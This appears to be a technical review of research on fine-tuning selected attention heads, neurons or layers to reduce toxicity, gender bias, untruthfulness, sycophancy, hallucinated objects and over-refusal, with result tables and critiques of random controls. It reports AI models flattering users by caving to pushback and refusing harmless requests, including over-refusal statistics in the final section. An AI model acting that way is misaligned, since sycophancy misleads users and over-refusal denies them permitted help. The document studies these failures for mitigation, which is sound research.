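The rise in toxicity after removing random heads has a precedent. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reversed the sign of the activations of 8, 16 or 32 heads in Mistral. Reversing heads linked to toxic words made the text less toxic, while reversing random heads left toxicity unchanged or increased it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) offers a possible reason. The random sets excluded the toxicity-linked heads, so the control disrupted only other heads, which may have been helping to keep the text civil. A matched control that increases toxicity can make a selection look better, so changing the selected heads should also produce less toxic text than the untouched model does.

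### Gender bias in GPT-2 small

The clearest experiment on training selected heads for bias is in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The researchers selected heads by causal effect and, unlike in *CausalDetox*, also fine-tuned random heads for comparison.

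They used 5,083 short prompts about professions, such as "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". For each prompt they made a second version with a word of the opposite gender, here "The man said that". Their first method is activation patching from the second prompt into the first, one head at a time. It measures bias as a ratio and each head's effect as the average proportional change in that ratio:

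b = P(pronoun against the stereotype) / P(stereotyped pronoun)

effect = average of (b after patching / b before patching − 1)

For example, if the model gives "he" a probability of 0.2 and "she" 0.6 after the nurse prompt, b is one third. If patching a head changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, b becomes 0.6 and the effect is 0.8.

The second method, automated circuit discovery, tests the connections between components and discards those that make little difference. The third, DiffMask+, learns a mask over all the heads at once. It searches for a small set of heads whose replacement changes the pronoun as much as possible and the model's other predictions as little as possible.

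The three methods agreed on five of their ten top heads, whereas three random lists of ten would almost never share even one. But the methods aren't independent, because all three replace activations with those from the same opposite-gender prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) compared less similar methods on Llama-7B, a 2023 model. The top 20 heads were in layers 15 to 31 when ranked by how directly their output favoured a gendered word, but were spread across all layers when ranked by the effect of removing them.

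Chintam and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on about 25,800 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, updating only certain weights. The bias columns show how often the model preferred the stereotyped option, so 50 per cent means no overall preference. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Weights trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
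| None | 58% | 63% | 84% | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 59% | 60% | 82% | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 58% | 60% | 81% | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 58% | 61% | 83% | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from activation patching | 56% | 62% | 82% | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 55% | 62% | 81% | 27.8 |

Training only ten heads avoided more than half of the damage to perplexity, but training random heads avoided just as much. Accuracy on a grammar test fell from 80 per cent to 77 or 78 with every method. Choosing which heads to train therefore did nothing to protect general language ability.

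Retraining the selected heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, while retraining random heads or the whole model did not. On WinoBias, a test of matching pronouns to one of two people, retraining the selected heads did slightly worse than retraining random ones. Different heads may matter for different kinds of stereotype. Earlier work on GPT-2, using sentences like those in WinoBias, found bias heads mainly in the middle layers, whereas Chintam and colleagues found theirs mostly in the final layers.

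Training the last four attention layers was much simpler, since it required no search for individual heads. It gave the lowest perplexity of any trained model and matched the best result on WinoBias and Professions. But it had no effect on CrowS-Pairs, so neither approach was better overall.

The results for heads from circuit discovery are identical to those for activation patching on every measure. This is suspicious because the two methods chose slightly different heads, and one set of results may have been entered twice. The comparison with random heads doesn't depend on these matching results, because DiffMask+ also reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs.

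### Correcting a stereotype too far

Later work kept the idea of locating bias first and then training only part of the model, but the criterion for locating it can be weaker. Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LFTF*, ran prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" through several open models and scored each transformer layer by

importance = 1 − cosine similarity(hidden state before the layer, hidden state after it)

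They fine-tuned the highest-scoring layer with a loss designed to reduce gender bias, and report that bias fell while the model kept its general abilities. The importance formula doesn't refer to gender, so a layer that heavily transforms every sentence would score highly even if it had nothing to do with bias. Showing that the choice of layer caused the improvement requires training other layers in the same way. Comparing the formula's scores on sentences about gender and on unrelated sentences would show whether it detects anything specific to gender.

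Qin and colleagues also found that four existing methods for editing facts in a model overcorrected stereotypes in Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 model. Many bias tests would miss this failure. In their example, the original model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53 per cent of the time and "he" 2 per cent. After editing, it used "he" every time. Across their test prompts, the average gap between the two pronouns' probabilities rose from 0.26 to at least 0.90.

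This edited model would do very well on a test that only counts stereotyped choices. The second test adds a clue such as "his" or "her" to the prompt and measures whether the model follows it. The original model scored 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, and all four edited versions scored zero. Anyone retraining bias-linked heads would need a test like this, because a model that ignores gender when the text specifies it has lost a useful ability.

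### How bias in hidden states shifts under LoRA

Ordinary LoRA can also change what a model associates with social groups without anyone intending it. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) looked for a quick way to detect such changes from the model's activations. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices, so their experiment doesn't test fine-tuning only selected components.

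Their method represents each sentence by the average of its activations in the final layer. Fine-tuning can distort the whole space of activations, which makes a direct comparison between two models unreliable. To get around this, they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They then measure how close neutral sentences about a group are to a set of positive sentences and a set of negative ones:

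B = average distance to negative sentences − average distance to positive sentences

ΔB = B after fine-tuning − B before fine-tuning

A negative ΔB means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. If the distances to the negative and positive sets are 2.0 and 1.8 before training, B is 0.2. If they are 1.9 and 2.0 afterwards, B is −0.1 and ΔB is −0.3.

The choice of sentences makes this score hard to interpret. The negative set includes statements about lying, but also one about unbearable pain and another about living under oppression for decades. A model that associates a minority with having suffered injustice could therefore score as more prejudiced against that minority.

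Jeliński and colleagues trained each model once on harmless data and once on half-harmful data, then blended the two versions' weights in different proportions to get seven models ranging from safe to harmful. They compared ΔB with the change in bias or toxicity in each model's answers. A strong negative correlation means that the internal shift matched the change in the answers.

| Test of the answers | Mistral-7B: full | LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B: full | LoRA | Gemma-3-4B: full | LoRA |
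|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful answers about groups) | −0.67 | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust (agreement with stereotypes) | −0.82 | −0.77 | −0.84 | −0.75 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen (toxic continuations) | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.62 | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Under LoRA the correlation was weaker in eight of the nine cases and nearly vanished for Gemma on one test. This means that the internal measure was a less reliable guide to how LoRA had changed the answers, not that LoRA causes less bias.

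Even the stronger correlations reflect a fairly coarse signal. Jeliński and colleagues fully fine-tuned 21 more Llama models on data with different amounts of harmful material. Average ΔB fell from 0.270 with no harmful material to −0.018 with 10 per cent, and only a little further, to −0.112, with 100 per cent. Among the models trained on at least some harmful data, the correlation between ΔB and the stereotype test was just −0.22. ΔB can therefore be used to detect harmful fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide to how bad the result is. Jeliński and colleagues also haven't ruled out that ΔB partly tracks how readily a model refuses.

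The measure takes about three minutes per model, while tests of the model's answers take between nine minutes and two and a half hours. That speed would make it practical to screen many head-restricted adapters and their matched controls during training. The measure uses only the final layer, so it can't show which heads caused a shift. It would also be risky as a training target, since Jeliński and colleagues warn that a model trained to keep ΔB small might still give biased answers.

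## Training only selected heads or neurons against falsehood and sycophancy

Chintam and colleagues' comparison of selected and random heads used a tiny model from 2019. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) ran a similar comparison on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, three models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to make the models more truthful and better at reasoning by training them on at most 500 examples per task.

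LoFiT has two rounds, and the model's original weights stay frozen in both. In the first, every attention head gets a list of scaling factors, A, with one entry for each number in the head's output:

new output = (1 + A) × old output, entry by entry

Training on the task adjusts all these factors at once, while a penalty keeps most of them near zero. Yin and colleagues rank the heads by the length of A, keep the top 3 or 10 per cent, and throw the scaling factors away. In the second round, each selected head gets an offset vector v, which training learns from the same examples:

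new output = old output + v

Only the offsets remain in the finished model. An offset is the same for every token and every prompt, so it doesn't change which tokens its own head attends to. The head's output matrix turns the offset into a fixed vector, which is added to the residual stream. Choosing a head for LoFiT therefore means choosing a layer and a limited set of possible directions for that vector. This is a much weaker intervention than training the head's weights.

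LoFiT also trains very few parameters. Tuning ten per cent of the heads in Llama 2-7B, or 96 heads, takes 12,288 parameters, compared with 4.19 million for the LoRA adapter in the same experiment. Yin and colleagues say LoFiT trains 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than other methods, but by their own counts the gap with LoRA is 260 to 340 times. Even including the scaling factors that it trains and then discards, LoFiT trains only about 3 per cent as many parameters as LoRA.

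Despite this, the two methods performed about equally well. Across the truthfulness and reasoning tests, LoFiT averaged 75.9 to LoRA's 77.1 on Gemma-7B, 74.1 to 72.6 on Llama 2-7B, and 75.6 to 75.1 on Llama 2-13B. LoRA was slightly ahead on a second group of tests covering common sense, reading and arithmetic.

### Random heads and heads from another task

The next table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with 3 per cent of heads selected. Yin and colleagues also trained truthfulness offsets in heads that LoFiT had chosen for the other two tasks, which were reasoning from counterfactual facts and working out family relationships.

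| Heads | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Highest probe accuracy, steered without training | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Random, trained | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| Chosen for counterfactuals, trained | 54.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Chosen for family relationships, trained | 55.2 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| Highest probe accuracy, trained | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
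| Chosen by LoFiT for truthfulness, trained | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

The heads LoFiT selected beat random ones by 2 to 12 points, while heads selected for another task did the same as random ones or worse. But random heads still achieved 61 to 91 per cent of the gain. Learning the offset mattered far more than choosing the heads. With the same probe-based rule for picking heads, replacing Li and colleagues' steering vectors with trained offsets raised accuracy by more than 20 points on every model.

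Probe accuracy was a reasonable guide to where to train. Across all three models and tasks, training random heads gave an average score of 69.4, compared with 71.9 for probe-selected heads and 73.4 for LoFiT's heads. In all three models, probe-selected heads beat random ones on truthfulness and counterfactuals but lost to them on family relationships. Using probes to pick whole layers averaged 67.2, which was worse than picking heads at random. On Llama 2-13B, it left truthfulness at 31.5, barely above the original model.

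Yin and colleagues also tested how truthfulness training affected other abilities, using the chat version of Llama 2-7B. LoRA raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 33.7 to 51.3 per cent but lowered trivia accuracy from 76.5 to 73.5. LoFiT raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 54.5 and left trivia accuracy almost unchanged at 76.7. A claim for selective training needs this kind of comparison, but it isn't clear that selecting heads caused the better result, because this test didn't include randomly chosen heads and an offset has little capacity to damage other abilities. They also didn't test refusal, which Mahmoud and colleagues found could collapse when a model was pushed towards truthfulness.

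### From a probe to 3 per cent of the neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) come closer to Tiwari's idea in *A Few Bad Neurons* because they use a probe to decide which weights to train. They studied sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models from 2024, and selected parts of the MLPs rather than attention heads.

They took questions from public collections and had Google's Gemini answer two versions of each, one neutral and one leading. The leading version contained a false belief that the user wanted confirmed, such as an expert panel's conclusion that a group of German Expressionist painters were Impressionists. They trained the probe on about 1,200 of the resulting examples. For the fine-tuning data, they paired the leading questions with honest answers.

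The probe reads sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. For each example, O'Brien and colleagues take the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the text, join the features from several layers into one long list, and fit a linear classifier. The classifier gives every feature a weight. To get from features back to the model, they multiply these weights by the autoencoder's decoder, which stores the vector that each feature stands for:

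scores = sum over features of (probe weight × decoder vector)

Suppose two features have probe weights of 2 and −1 and decoder vectors of (0.5, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.3, 0.1). The scores are then (1.0, −0.3, 0.1), so the first position matters most. O'Brien and colleagues pool the scores from all the chosen layers and take the largest by absolute value until they make up 20 per cent of the total. This selected 3.2 per cent of the positions in the smaller model and 2.8 per cent in the larger one, so the selected scores are, on average, six or seven times the size of the average score.

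The positions that O'Brien and colleagues call neurons don't seem to be neurons in the usual sense. The score list has one entry for each number in the vector that enters the MLP, whereas the more numerous neurons are inside the MLP. For each selected position, the mask unfreezes a column of the two matrices applied to that vector and a row of the matrix that produces the MLP's output. In the usual software layout, these weights connect every neuron in the layer to that position in the input and output. The method would then train a small fraction of every neuron's weights instead of training selected neurons in full.

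O'Brien and colleagues trained with AdamW, which shrinks weights during training, and they don't describe blocking this for the masked weights. Unless they blocked it, the "frozen" weights in those matrices changed too.

### Mixed results on Gemma-2

Three of the tests use multiple-choice questions about language research, philosophy and politics, posed after the user has revealed an opinion, and count how often the model picks the answer that matches that opinion. In a fourth, the model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral reply. The last two rows come from Syco-Bench and measure how far the model's position follows the user's and how readily it accepts delusional statements. Higher scores mean more sycophancy in every row. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with a probe on raw activations.

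| Test | 2B: untouched | Feature probe | Raw probe | 9B: untouched | Feature probe | Raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 98.6% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 98.7% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Open-ended | 37.0% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| Mirroring the user | 4.39 | 2.68 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
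| Accepting delusions | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.20 |

In the reported numbers, sycophancy rose on politics in both models. On the open-ended test, it stayed the same in the smaller model and rose by only three answers out of 27 in the larger one. The written summary of these results, however, says sycophancy fell on all of the first four tests.

The two falls to 50 per cent don't necessarily show that Gemma learned to ignore users' opinions. If a test balances those opinions, a model that ignores them will match the user about half the time, but so will a model that always picks the first option. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, saw this kind of failure while training Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Late in training, it gave the same answer to every true-or-false question. Its measured sycophancy fell to zero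 because its answer never changed under pressure, and its accuracy fell to 49 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues don't report how often Gemma chose each option, which would help show whether it did something similar. The politics result counts against the idea that Gemma learned to ignore the user's opinion, since a model that had done so should have stayed near 50 per cent there.

*A Few Bad Neurons* includes no test of general ability. The training loss penalizes drift from the original model's predictions, but the paper doesn't report how far the trained models drifted. An earlier abstract says that the method "avoids distributional shift", but the 2026 abstract omits this claim. The later version warns that training so few neurons makes it easy to overtrain and cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities.

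The experiments also lacked a comparison with random neurons. The nearest substitute is the raw-activation probe, which gave quite similar results even though its highest-scoring positions were very different. This could mean that both probes found useful places to train, or equally that the training data caused most of the effect and the choice of positions mattered little.

### Pinpoint tuning and its random heads

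O'Brien and colleagues used pinpoint tuning as one of their baselines, and it had almost no effect on their multiple-choice tests. Chen, Huang and colleagues developed the method in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) for a different kind of sycophancy, in which a user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model apologises and changes its answer.

They chose heads with path patching, a stricter form of activation patching. They ran the model on a conversation in which the user objected, and again on one in which the user agreed. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, while holding all the other heads and MLPs at their original values. This isolates the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later components. The score for each head was the proportional change in

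F = score for "Apologies" / (score for "Apologies" + score for "Yes")

where the scores are the model's normalised preferences for those opening words. About 4 per cent of heads had a noticeable effect. As Chen and colleagues disabled these heads in Llama-2-13B one after another, the rate of apologies fell from 100 to 18 per cent. They then trained the top 64 of the model's 1,600 heads and froze everything else.

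The table below measures sycophancy by how often the model kept its first answer and how often it kept a correct first answer. The last column shows accuracy on school mathematics.

| Training of Llama-2-13B | Stood by answer | Kept correct answer | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | Not reported |
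| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| LoRA on the 64 selected heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

Training only the selected heads reduced sycophancy more than training all the weights did, without the loss in mathematics. The same pattern held on Mistral-7B, where full fine-tuning cut accuracy on a reasoning test from 66 to 8 per cent and pinpoint tuning left it at 67. But ordinary LoRA preserved general ability just as well, so preserving it doesn't require choosing heads.

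On both measures of sycophancy, training random heads achieved more than 80 per cent of the improvement that training the selected heads did. Chen and colleagues tried five random sets, whose results had a standard deviation of 7.4 points on the first measure and 4.7 on the second. The selected heads did about 1.6 and 2.7 standard deviations better, so path patching probably found better heads. Accuracy on first answers was slightly higher with the random heads, at 49.5 per cent against 47.0 per cent with the selected heads. Without a mathematics score for the random heads, we can't tell whether selecting heads protected anything that training 64 random heads would have damaged.

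LoRA on the selected heads is the closest match to Tiwari's selective application, except that the heads are selected by their causal effect. It beat ordinary LoRA by 16 points on standing by answers and by 6.5 points on keeping correct ones. Standing by answers is a doubtful goal by itself, because the measure appears to include wrong answers. Fewer than half of the pinpoint-tuned model's first answers were correct, so a model with similar accuracy that stands by 86 per cent of its answers would be keeping many wrong ones.

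Pinpoint tuning's failure in O'Brien and colleagues' tests isn't surprising, because Chen and colleagues had found much the same thing. On the questions about language research, philosophy and politics, Chen and colleagues' pinpoint-tuned Llama-2-13B matched the user's opinion 81.3 per cent of the time, down only slightly from 83.5. Full fine-tuning did little better, at 80.7. Learning to withstand "Are you sure?" apparently doesn't teach a model to disregard the user's stated opinions, whichever weights one trains. O'Brien and colleagues also used different training data for the two methods, so their experiment doesn't show that neurons are a better target than heads.

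Mytsyk and colleagues made a fairer comparison in August 2026. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from 2025, on 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's stated view. One version used LoRA on 32 heads chosen by path patching. Another used synthetic-data tuning, which trained the model to give the correct answer whatever the user said, with LoRA not restricted to selected heads. They tested both on 100 questions, first with the training instructions and then with different ones that also asked for a prediction.

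| Method | Answers that flipped, training instructions | Answers that flipped, new instructions | Change in accuracy under pressure, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 selected heads | 3% | 19% | −12 points |
| Synthetic-data tuning | 1% | 2% | +22 points |

With the new instructions, the pinpoint-tuned model also lost 15 points of accuracy when the user expressed no view, so the training had harmed more than its resistance to pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning only 32 heads on one instruction format taught behaviour that didn't transfer. This result comes from one training run per method on one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a narrower change to the weights will produce a narrower change in behaviour.

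### Which components carry sycophancy?

Genadi and colleagues found that steering helped in attention heads but not in MLPs. They also compared each probe's direction with a random direction in the same kind of component. The table shows how often a correct first answer became wrong after the user objected.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful, no steering | 40.7% | 37.5% |
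| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |

The probe direction worked no better than a random one in the MLPs but clearly better in the heads, although on Llama a random direction in the heads achieved a third of the reduction. Comparing with random directions tests the direction but not the choice of heads, since Genadi and colleagues didn't steer the same number of randomly chosen heads, each along its own probe direction. The benefit was also smaller on other questions. On a school-level science test, steering lowered Gemma's rate only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent.

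Path patching and probes found heads that behave in similar ways. The heads Chen and colleagues selected with path patching attended to the user's challenge about three times as much as other heads did. The heads that scored best in Genadi and colleagues' probing concentrated their attention on the user's objection and the model's own apology. The two teams studied different models, so their results don't show that both methods would pick the same heads.

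A probe can also fail to distinguish heads that have opposite effects. Disabling Chen and colleagues' heads made the model apologise less, whereas disabling the heads that Pandey identified in Gemma-2-2B made that model far more sycophantic. Pandey's heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and the model's ability to disagree depends on that signal. Both kinds of head could help a classifier tell sycophantic conversations from honest ones, but it might be better to retrain Chen and colleagues' heads and freeze Pandey's. Training can evidently reduce sycophancy without changing what a probe detects. When Pandey trained two models against sycophancy, it fell by 46 to 93 per cent, but there was no change in how well a probe carried over between judging facts and responding to pressure.

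Other work complicates the case for targeting heads. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026) traces the behaviour to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. Noël reduced sycophancy without training by compressing the matrix's strongest direction. This is consistent with Genadi and colleagues' finding that MLP probes are poor guides to steering, because Noël found the layer from its weights, not with a probe.

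*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguished three kinds of sycophancy and found dedicated heads for only one. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for that kind than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. Several important heads could also stand in for one another, so removing the top six together did much less than their separate effects suggested. Pinpoint tuning and the LLaVA study ranked heads by testing them one at a time, so their rankings may not account for this redundancy.

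### Invented objects and shorter captions in LLaVA

Training random heads gave most of the benefit in Chen and colleagues' experiment but none in Sandhu and colleagues' LLaVA experiment. In the LLaVA experiment, invented objects made up 13.1 per cent of all object mentions after training random heads and 5.4 per cent after training the selected ones.

Caption length may explain part of the contrast. The training pairs taught the model to prefer human captions, which are short, over its own captions with invented objects. Training the random heads may have shortened captions less, but Sandhu and colleagues don't report how long that model's captions were. Counting mistakes per mention doesn't remove the problem, because LLaVA invents objects at a higher rate in longer captions. In the untouched model, 10.7 per cent of mentions were invented when captions were capped at 64 tokens, and 17.9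 per cent when the cap was 128.

To examine the effect of length, Sandhu and colleagues set the same maximum for both models on 400 images.

| Maximum tokens | Untouched: words | Captions with an invented object | Selected heads: words | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 28.4 | 22.3% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 27.6 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 45.0 | 22.3% |

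Under the same token limit, the trained model writes shorter captions because it stops early. The lengths are closer when the untouched model is limited to 64 tokens and the trained one to 128, which gave 49.5 and 45 words. The gap between the models is then about 6 points, compared with 10.5 in the main test. Per mention, it nearly disappears, at 10.7 against 9.5 per cent. This comparison is still rough, because the 64-token limit cut off many of the untouched model's captions.

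The trained model's result at 80 tokens is also odd, because its average caption length fell from 28.4 words to 27.6. If the model always chose the most probable next token, a higher limit could lengthen a caption but never shorten one, so something else must have differed between the runs.

Sandhu and colleagues combined the adapter with a rule that makes object words less likely whenever the selected heads attend only weakly to the image. This further lowered the share of captions with invented objects, to 23 per cent. But the share of objects in the picture that were mentioned in the captions also fell, from 78 to 70 per cent. Using the top 16 heads worked as well as using 32, which suggests that the exact number isn't critical.

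They didn't train an ordinary LoRA adapter on all the heads using the same caption pairs, and they list this among the controls still needed. Without that control, their experiment can't show whether training only the selected heads is better than training all of them.

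## Restricting LoRA to the layers that separate harmful from harmless requests

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares training a selected block of layers with LoRA to training all the layers with the same method. The LLaVA experiment, which selected heads instead of whole layers, lacked this kind of comparison. The method, GOAL, is meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests without making it answer harmful ones.

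### Over-refusal as a cost of safety training

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Safety training often causes this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes an extreme case in which the LoRA training data contained only about 700 harmful requests paired with refusals. Across six models and five categories of harm, the trained models refused 93 to 100 per cent of harmful requests, but also 18.6 to 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. All these models would appear very safe on a test that contained only harmful requests.

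Defences against jailbreaks can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that one defence cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 5.5 per cent but made the model refuse 76 per cent of harmless test prompts. They also trained probes to distinguish plainly harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones. The probes did this well but tended to misclassify harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

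Reducing over-refusal can make a model less safe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three training-free remedies on four Llama models, and all three increased compliance with unsafe prompts as well as safe ones. Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they halved the weight of harmful examples in training. The share of safe responses to JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, fell from 96 to 86 per cent.

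Over-refusal persists in some newer models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested each model on 12 harmless biology prompts, running each prompt five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42 per cent.

### Choosing layers by how fast a gap grows

Chen and colleagues call their layer test a "probe", but it doesn't involve a trained classifier. They run harmless and harmful prompts through the model before training and save the activation at the last token after every layer. They then measure the cosine similarity of random pairs, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some pairs contain two harmless prompts, some two harmful ones, and some one of each. For each layer, they calculate

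gap = (harmless–harmless similarity + harmful–harmful similarity) / 2 − harmless–harmful similarity

Here is an invented model with three layers:

| Layer | Harmless–harmless | Harmful–harmful | Harmless–harmful | Gap | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | – |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The separation between harmful and harmless requests is greatest at layer 3 but grows fastest between layers 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues want to train the layers where the separation develops, not those where it is already complete, so a researcher choosing a block of two layers would train layers 1 and 2.

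In real models, they set the block to about a third of the layers and choose the one with the highest average growth. When one averages the growth over a block, the gaps in the middle cancel out:

average growth = (gap at last layer − gap at first layer) / (number of layers − 1)

The test therefore ignores how the gap grows within a block. If the gap jumped at one layer in the middle of the model and stayed flat everywhere else, ten different blocks of 11 layers would tie, so the exact boundaries may not mean much.

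The test selected layers 12 to 22 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 13 to 26 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B-Chat, and 15 to 23 of the 28 in Gemma-7B. In the two Llama models, the selected layers are almost exactly the middle third, which a researcher could have picked without running the test.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) made a similar comparison of prompt pairs but selected a different block, which it proposes freezing instead of training. The final range for Llama-2-7B-Chat was layers 6 to 14, according to Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper. Only three of those nine layers are in GOAL's block. The earlier method first measured similarity, then adjusted the block's boundaries by scaling the layers' weights and counting how many harmless requests the model refused. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that the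 similarity stage gave consistent results across ten datasets, but it couldn't identify a unique block with the second stage. GOAL uses only a similarity test, so it avoids the stage that failed to replicate, but consistent results don't show that the selected layers are the best ones to train.

### What GOAL adds to ordinary training

The training set has 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless requests that look dangerous, also with helpful answers. GOAL adds two things to ordinary LoRA training on these examples.

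The first changes some of the gradients. Refusals resemble one another, so harmful examples tend to push the weights in similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78 per cent of the total squared length of the harmful examples' gradients. GOAL takes the gradients of the harmless examples that look dangerous and removes the part that lies along the ten main directions, so that training on these examples doesn't follow the directions associated with refusal. It leaves the other gradients unchanged. Other methods instead project the updates onto directions considered safe.

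The second addition is a contrastive loss. It pushes the activations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and pulls the activations of prompts of the same kind together. GOAL computes this loss at the final layer but updates only the adapters in the selected block.

Chen and colleagues tested these additions on 225 harmless prompts from *XSTest* (2023), a set written to expose over-refusal. They trained layers 12 to 22 of Llama-2-7B-Chat in every case. The model answered 89.8 per cent of the prompts with ordinary LoRA, 92.0 per cent with the changed gradients alone, 90.7 per cent with the contrastive loss alone, and 95.1 per cent with both. Using both additions led the model to answer 12 more prompts than ordinary LoRA did.

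One control suggests caution about small differences between runs. Chen and colleagues removed ten random directions instead of the ten refusal directions. The selected block would have about 1.4 million trainable parameters even with only one adapted attention matrix per layer. Ten random directions should therefore contain less than a hundred-thousandth of a typical gradient's squared length, and removing them should have made almost no difference. Yet the XSTest score fell from 89.8 to 84.9 per cent, far more than the 0.7-point variation across random seeds with ordinary LoRA. Either the random directions were not drawn from the whole space of trainable weights, or something else differed between the runs.

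### Early, middle, late and all layers

For the main layer comparison, Chen and colleagues trained different parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the full GOAL method. The table also includes ordinary LoRA and two GOAL variants from an appendix. The first five result columns show the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered. The last two show the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts, first on JailbreakBench and then on 516 prompts from four other sets. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

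| Layers trained | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot | JailbreakBench | Other harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Early (1–11) | 82.7 | 61.9 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 96 | 99.2 |
| Selected (12–22) | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 96 | 98.6 |
| Late (23–32) | 80.9 | 56.0 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 74.9 | 97 | 98.3 |
| All (1–32) | 95.6 | 77.0 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 88.9 | 97 | 99.4 |
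| Shifted block (14–24) | 84.0 | 62.4 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Layer 13 only | 78.7 | 53.4 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 71.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Selected (12–22), ordinary LoRA | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 96 | 97.9 |

Fine-tuning the selected block worked clearly better than fine-tuning the early or late block. The resulting model answered 28 more XSTest prompts than the early-block model and 32 more than the late-block model, and it did better on all five sets of harmless prompts. The late block has 10 layers and the other two have 11, but one missing layer is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

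Training only the selected block gave almost the same results as training every layer. The XSTest scores differed by one prompt out of 225, and the JailbreakBench scores by one out of 100. On the other harmful prompts, the model with all layers trained gave three unsafe answers and the selected-block model gave seven. The selected-block model did better only on CoCoNot, by five prompts out of 379. These differences are all small enough to come from the choice of random seed.

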